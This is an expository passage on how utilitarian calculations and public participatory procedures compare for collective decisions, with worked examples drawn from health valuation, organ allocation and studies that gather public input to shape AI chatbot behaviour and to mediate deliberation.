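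Together, these arguments provide a utilitarian case for elections, courts and appeals. Officials who could override a vote whenever they calculated that it would do more good would make mistakes, reward their friends and lose public cooperation. A utilitarian therefore has good reasons to let institutions restrain a machine, even one that estimates utility better than the voters do.

But these reasons for holding elections would disappear if a machine became so reliable, and people so compliant, that elections no longer improved results. For Rawls and Tasioulas, citizens would still have a claim to govern themselves. For now, the two sides would recommend much the same safeguards, since no machine has been shown to be that reliable.

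### How governments already put numbers on lives

Governments already use measures close to the ones that critics object to. One is the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or the extra wages they will accept to slightly increase it. Suppose that 10,000 workers each accept an extra $1,370 a year for a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. On average, one of them will die, and together they receive $13.7 million, the value the US Department of Transportation set for 2024. A guardrail program that costs $40 million would pass a cost-benefit test if it were expected to prevent four deaths, a benefit of $54.8 million, but fail if it were expected to prevent only two, a benefit of $27.4 million.

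The department uses the same figure for rich and poor people, though rich people would pay more to avoid the same risk. The figure isn't a price for any particular person's life. Federal agencies choose their own figures under guidance from the White House budget office, which reviews the analysis behind major rules. The public can comment on proposed rules, and people harmed by a final rule can often challenge it in court.

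Public pressure has changed how agencies value lives. In the early 2000s, an alternative analysis by the Environmental Protection Agency valued the lives of people over 70 at 37 percent less than those of younger adults. Critics called this a "senior death discount," and the agency abandoned it in 2003. The method had some basis in research on what people would pay, but many citizens objected to the state treating them this way.

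Health services often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health counts as less. Suppose a drug lets a patient live four years at a quality of 0.75 instead of two years at 0.5. It adds 4 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. If the drug costs an extra £64,000, each added QALY costs £32,000.

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether that is good value. The quality weights come from surveys of the public, and committees that include clinicians, economists and lay members make the recommendations. Companies and patient groups can comment on drafts and appeal. For many years, NICE normally accepted drugs that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, the UK government announced that the range would rise to £25,000 to £35,000 as part of a deal on medicines with the United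 States. The drug in the example would cost too much under the old range but could pass under the new one, though nothing about the drug or its patients has changed.

QALYs also raise Metz's worry about dignity. Ten more years of life count as 10 QALYs for someone in full health but only 6 for someone with a lasting disability rated at 0.6. Partly for this reason, the US Congress restricted Medicare's use of such measures in 2010. NICE's committees can consider other factors, which reduces the problem but means that their decisions don't follow from the figures alone.

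### An algorithm that allocates livers

In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that distributes donated organs in the UK, introduced a national scheme for livers. Previously, transplant centers mostly chose among their own patients. Under the new scheme's published policy, the most urgent cases come first. For most other livers from brain-dead adult donors, a computer estimates how long each suitable adult patient would live over the next five years with the transplant and without it. The difference is the patient's Transplant Benefit Score, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The statistical model is much simpler than a modern language model, but the scheme follows the same procedure as many proposed ethical machines.

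The calculation has a clear public purpose, and researchers involved in the scheme reported in 2024 that fewer patients died while waiting after it began. But the five-year limit has a large effect, as these invented figures show:

| | Years of life in the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Five-year gain | Twenty-year gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient aged 30** | 3.2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | **11** |
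| **Patient aged 60** | 2.4 | 4.4 | **2.0** | 7 |

Counting benefits over twenty years instead of five puts the younger patient ahead of the older one. In a 2024 modeling study by Attia and colleagues, the score tended to rank older patients above younger ones. The same year, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the five-year limit was a basic flaw because it ignores most of what a young patient stands to gain.

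A longer horizon would not be neutral either, since it would favor the young more strongly. Predictions over twenty years are also less reliable. More data could improve them, but it can't determine how much a patient's age should matter. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, which is about AI in clinical care, argues more generally that technical metrics can inform such choices but can't resolve them.

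The scheme partly meets the two conditions for unelected officials. NHS Blood and Transplant answers to health ministers, and it published enough about its method for outsiders to find the problem. A specialist advisory group, made up mostly of transplant professionals, helps set the policy. Patients have a much harder time contesting the result, because someone who urgently needs a liver can't wait for a committee to revise the formula. A body like this could strengthen its position by publishing how several time horizons would affect different age groups, asking the public to weigh those effects, and requiring a named committee to explain its choice.

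### Which objections would better figures answer?

We can sort the objections by asking whether each would still apply if the machine's predictions were perfect, and whether it would still apply if the people affected had real democratic control.

| Objection | Would perfect predictions answer it? | Would democratic control answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges how long patients will live | Yes | No |
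| Five years is the wrong horizon | No | Partly |
| The sum permits killing one person to save two | No | No |
| Nobody gave the machine's owner authority | No | Yes |
| A company gains too much power over the town | No | Yes, if the town can enforce its rules |

The first three are about the calculation. Only the first is a technical problem, since choosing the horizon is a value judgment and the objection to killing limits what any sum may justify. Democratic control can't remove that limit, because a majority can violate dignity as thoroughly as a machine can. It can help with the horizon by letting voters make a contested choice legitimately, though they might still choose badly.

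The last two are about who controls the machine, and they apply to any method of deciding. A company that imposed a human-rights principle or a thick model of value on a town without permission would face the same complaint as one that imposed a utilitarian sum. But a council that adopts a sum openly, protects basic rights from it and can overrule the result has answered much of the argument from legitimacy. South's residents could still think plan B is unfair, but they would know whom to hold responsible and how to seek a different decision.

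## Do procedures that involve the public do better?

Procedures that involve the public do better on some measures. In several trials, people preferred the result of a public procedure to the alternative they were shown. But researchers have mostly measured approval and agreement, and rarely tracked what happens to the people who lose. Many of these procedures also include something like a utility calculation.

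### Asking the public how a chatbot should behave

OpenAI has tried to find out how people want a chatbot to answer contested questions, such as whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) used answers from about 1,000 people in 19 countries. For each question, participants ranked four possible replies. They then rated criteria for a good reply, such as presenting both sides, from –10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria.

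For each criterion that a reply meets, the researchers multiply the criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. They add up the results and divide by the highest possible score. Suppose 16 people rate the criterion "take a clear stance." Nine give it 6 and seven give it –10, so the average is –1. The fourth root of 16 is 2, so a reply that takes a clear stance loses 2 points before the final division, even though most of the raters wanted one.

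This is close to adding up utilities. Strong feelings count for more than weak ones, and one person's 10 counts as much as another's, as in the early program Jeremy. The formula also gives individuals a lot of weight. Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, so a single rating of 10 contributes 10 points, as much as an average rating of 5 from 16 people.

Hitzig and colleagues measured success by how well the scores predicted people's rankings of new replies. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants ranked the higher-scoring reply above the other in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, ordering about three-quarters of the pairs correctly. No single score could predict everyone's rankings, because the participants disagreed with one another. The criteria clearly capture something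 people want, but the study doesn't show that a model trained on them would treat anyone better.

The same participants had already contributed to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which compared their rankings of replies with the company's Model Spec, a document that sets out how its models should behave. A language model ranked the replies according to its reading of the Spec, which participants didn't read themselves, and people agreed with the model about 80 percent of the time. They disagreed with it most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. The 80 percent figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model had learned from data about human preferences and may have followed those preferences where the Spec was vague.

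An earlier trial went further by training a model on the result. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 US adults to help write a constitution, a list of principles that a language model learns to follow. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements.

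Polis sorts people into opinion groups by how they vote, and in this case it found two. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed with it. These invented figures show the effect when one group is twice as large as the other:

| | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Statement 1** | 100% | 50% | **83%** | 0.50 |
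| **Statement 2** | 75% | 75% | 75% | **0.56** |

Statement 2 wins although fewer people agree with it. Like Nash's rule for bargaining, multiplication gives a score of zero to anything that one side completely rejects. It also gives both groups equal influence whatever their size. People could only agree, disagree or pass, so their votes don't show how strong their preferences were.

The researchers kept the statements with the highest scores until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well on tests of language and math, and people found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, while the other was more harmless by a barely significant margin.

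Surprisingly, the public's model matched Americans' answers to opinion polls slightly less well than the other model did, across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the participants had asked for impartiality, so the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. A model can therefore follow the rules people choose for it without sharing their opinions, which is a good reason to ask people about rules and not just copy their views.

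Votes and ratings don't show why people want something. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, therefore built a constitution partly from people's written reasons for their choices. In one example, someone preferred the longer of two replies to a nonsense question. The choice alone might suggest that the person wanted more detail, but their written reason was that the shorter reply sounded dismissive. Survey participants preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from choices alone, both for themselves and for general use. The two constitutions made little difference to models' scores on standard tests.

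### How five opinions become one statement

Instead of writing rules for a machine, a group can use a machine to help it find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system for this and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It works in five steps:

1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
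2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each draft, and converts its predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings. The participants then see a few drafts and rank them for themselves, and the same rule picks the winner.
5. Participants write criticisms of the winner. The machine uses them to draft revised statements, the group ranks those, and everyone finally chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

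The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. Suppose that in a group of nine, draft P beats Q by 7 votes to 2, Q beats R by 6 to 3, and R beats P by 5 to 4. With three drafts in a cycle, the method in effect ignores the narrowest majority, so P wins. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote, which is useful when a language model writes the drafts.

Something like utility enters at the third step, where the machine predicts each person's ratings. It then keeps only the order of those ratings, so it doesn't have to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, explains that an earlier version of the system did make such comparisons. The researchers tried rules ranging from a utilitarian sum of predicted ratings to Rawls's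 maximin, but worried that people could manipulate these rules by exaggerating their preferences.

More than 5,700 people in the UK took part in the experiments. In one experiment, a member of each group acted as mediator and could earn a bonus if the group preferred their statement to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

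The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of a group from the larger side's. It rose by about eight percentage points on average, equivalent to four people in a hundred switching to the larger side. Agreement didn't rise in groups that only read each other's opinions. It seemed to rise when participants preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

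The most encouraging finding is how minorities were treated. The minority made up 29 percent of a divided group on average, and an analysis of the text gave its views a weight of 29 percent in the first statement and 36 percent in the revised one. The voting system for self-driving cars had no step for an outvoted group to object to a draft. However, a statement can mention your view and still recommend what you oppose, and the researchers didn't study how decisions affected people.

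Some disagreements are too deep for one statement to capture. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, uses a language model to produce several statements that together represent everyone. In a trial, the method reduced the free-text opinions of 100 people to five statements. The language model predicted each person's utility for any statement and wrote statements that a given subset of people would like.

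With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. The method aims to prevent cases where 20 people all rate the statements that represent them below, say, 4 out of 5, when there is another statement they would all rate 4 or higher. A minority of 20 with a shared view can therefore claim a statement of its own, however much the other 80 dislike it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. According to a follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), the guarantee assumes that the language model answers perfectly. It also assumes that a rating of 4 means the same thing from everyone. The method produces several statements, which don't help a town choose a single flood plan.

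### A rule for sharing money

People in the trials above judged words, but participants in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) voted on a rule that affected their earnings. Groups of four played a public goods game in which one player usually started each round with more coins than the others. The shared fund grew by 60 percent, and the rule then divided it among the players.

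Suppose the richer player gives 5 of 10 coins, and each of the three poorer players gives all 4 of theirs. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2. Three standard rules would divide it as follows:

| | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares** | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| **In proportion to coins given** | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| **In proportion to the fraction of one's coins given** | 3.9 | 7.8 |

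The researchers used an AI system to search for a rule that players would like better. They first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. These simulated players voted according to how much they received relative to the coins they started with. The AI system then adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible, so it was still maximizing an expected value, but of votes instead of welfare.

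The rule it found resembles the third one in the table, except that it pays almost nothing to players who give less than about half their coins. Real players then tried it alongside each standard rule and voted. It won 66 percent of votes against equal shares, 61 percent against the second rule, and 54.5 percent against the third. It also won 63 percent against human referees who had practiced dividing the fund to win votes.

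A rule's chance of being used in the final rounds equaled its share of the vote, so nobody could gain by voting dishonestly, as in a random dictatorship. The researchers also recorded what each player earned, so this trial comes closest to measuring outcomes for those who lose. The losers were mostly the richer players, whose money the rule redistributed. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the same method could benefit a majority while harming a disadvantaged minority, and suggest building protections into the system's objective.

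### Who takes part, and who sets the agenda?

A thousand people are a small sample of a chatbot's users. OpenAI's participants had to read English, and Anthropic's trial excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. But Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected preferences from 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries. Tessler and colleagues repeated their experiment as a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population, and again found that agreement rose. A representative sample of a country may still include hardly anyone from the district that floods, so a town would also need to recruit the people with the most to lose.

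Organizers influence the result even when the sample is good. In Anthropic's trial, the researchers wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, removed duplicates and irrelevant proposals, and set the cutoff for inclusion. They argue that their opening statements made little difference, since 275 statements remained after moderation. That argument is reasonable, but the cutoff did matter. A statement supported by 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other would have scored 0.72, just missing the threshold of 0.723. The researchers also let the model decide what to do when two principles conflict, although much of politics consists of settling such conflicts.

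*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that this process has no formal guarantees and ignores established results from social choice theory. It proposes borrowing rules from elections with several winners, which can guarantee groups a share of the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that principles chosen by most participants would also govern those who disagreed. Multiplying the groups' support reduces this problem, since a majority in one group isn't enough, but it doesn't help people outnumbered within their own group.

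An organizer can also leave the choice of rule to a language model without noticing. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) gave models the preferences of a group and asked them to choose for everyone. When nobody specified how to combine the preferences, GPT's choices fitted one particular aggregation rule 95.5 percent of the time in the first experiment, compared with 59.2 percent for Qwen and 43.9 percent for Claude. Telling the models that the users had delegated the decision to them changed most of these figures, raising some and lowering others. A town that asked a chatbot to "pick the best plan for everyone" would therefore get an aggregation rule that depended on which chatbot it used and how it phrased the request.

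### Does anyone have to follow the result?

Procedures that involve the public usually don't do better. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which proposed changes to its Model Spec to adopt, and the company didn't check the final wording with participants. It had some reason to keep control, because participants judged single replies and couldn't tell from those whether a permissive rule would allow someone to manipulate voters on a large scale. But South's residents would hardly be satisfied with a procedure that let the supplier of the flood controller set aside their views.

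Public input sometimes changes real systems. In 2024, Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from its trial to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a larger example from the United States, where patients, doctors and others affected helped redesign the formula for allocating donated kidneys, a process that took 20 years. The old formula used time on the waiting list and expected years of life gained, which raised worries about discrimination against older patients. The new one weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

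AI could make such a process much faster, since the Habermas Machine drafts a statement in seconds, though writing statements probably didn't take up most of those 20 years. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that democratic institutions currently lack the capacity to govern deliberation that uses AI. A town could address part of this problem by committing its council in advance to adopt the result or publicly explain why it rejected it.

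### Do the results say anything?

A machine that has to win everyone's approval may write statements too vague for anyone to object to, but this didn't happen in the small groups that Tessler and colleagues studied. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators', and participants still preferred them after the researchers accounted for their greater length.

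The danger grows with the size of the group. Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that a system built to win the approval of thousands of people might write short, bland statements, and that nobody could easily check whether it had made up some of the opinions. They suggest working in stages. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system would write a statement of common ground for each table, then for each group of ten tables, and finally for all ten groups together. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage.

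The suggestion is sensible but untested, and it creates a new risk for minorities. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 residents (5 percent) live beside the river, and all residents sit at random at tables of ten. About 60 percent of the tables would have no riverside resident (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6), and most of the others would have only one. Their concern could disappear from the statements before the second stage, even though 50 people share it. Seating some of them together would help, as would a set of statements like the one Fish and colleagues propose.

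### When a model votes for you

Many of these methods replace a person's own judgment with a model's prediction of what they want. This saves time, but prediction errors can change the result. Koster and colleagues published both simulated and real votes from their game. In its most unequal version, the AI system's rule won 51 percent of the vote against its strongest rival among simulated players, but only 43.5 percent among real players. Some of that gap may be chance, but the researchers would have declared the wrong winner if they had relied on the simulation.

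Errors are also unlikely to affect everyone equally. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that a model may misjudge people who write in nonstandard English or another language, which would be like giving some voters a confusing ballot. They suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions. As another safeguard, participants in the Habermas Machine rank the leading drafts themselves, but they can't rank a draft they never saw because the model wrongly predicted they would dislike it.

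The problem gets worse if a rule stays in use for years. *The End Justifies the Mean*, a 2026 paper on turning people's preferences into a fixed ranking rule, points out that such a rule may override the same people repeatedly. A group that loses an election can look for new allies before the next vote, but a model of that group's preferences will keep producing the same losing votes until someone updates it.

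Even perfect predictions would not teach people to work through disagreements. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that citizens' assemblies build this ability, which weakens without practice. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments never spoke to one another, which protects shy people from social pressure. But neighbors who have to share a river may need the trust that comes from meeting.

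### What would a fair comparison need?

To find out whether a public procedure does better than a machine that maximizes utility, researchers would have to give both the same decisions, options and information. They could recruit several hundred groups and give each a budget to protect its members against simulated floods, with real money at stake. In some groups, chosen at random, members would report their utilities to a machine, which would pick the plan with the highest total. The researchers would need to fix the machine's method for comparing different people's utilities in advance. The other groups would discuss the plans and vote, perhaps with help from an AI mediator.

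Choosing the measure of success is the hardest part. Counting votes would favor the procedure designed around votes, and using the machine's own utilities would guarantee that the machine scored best. The researchers would need to measure afterward how each member had fared, including the worst-off, and whether the losers accepted the result and kept to it. They would also need to study a series of decisions to see whether the same people kept losing.

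None of the trials described here made this comparison. Koster and colleagues came closest when they trained a second AI system on simulated players who maximized their own earnings. Real players preferred the first system's rule by 57 percent to 43. But both systems were trained to win votes, so the experiment compared models of human behavior rather than goals.

Their data also suggest that people may reject a rule that in theory maximizes the group's total earnings. Each coin in the fund adds 0.6 coins to that total, so a machine that maximized it would choose a rule that gets everyone to give everything. The second rule in the table should lead selfish players to do this, because it returns 1.6 coins for each coin a player gives. Yet 61 percent of players voted for the AI system's rule over that one. The vote can't show that they were right, because real players didn't always give everything,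 and because a coin may be worth more to a player who starts with two than to one who starts with ten.
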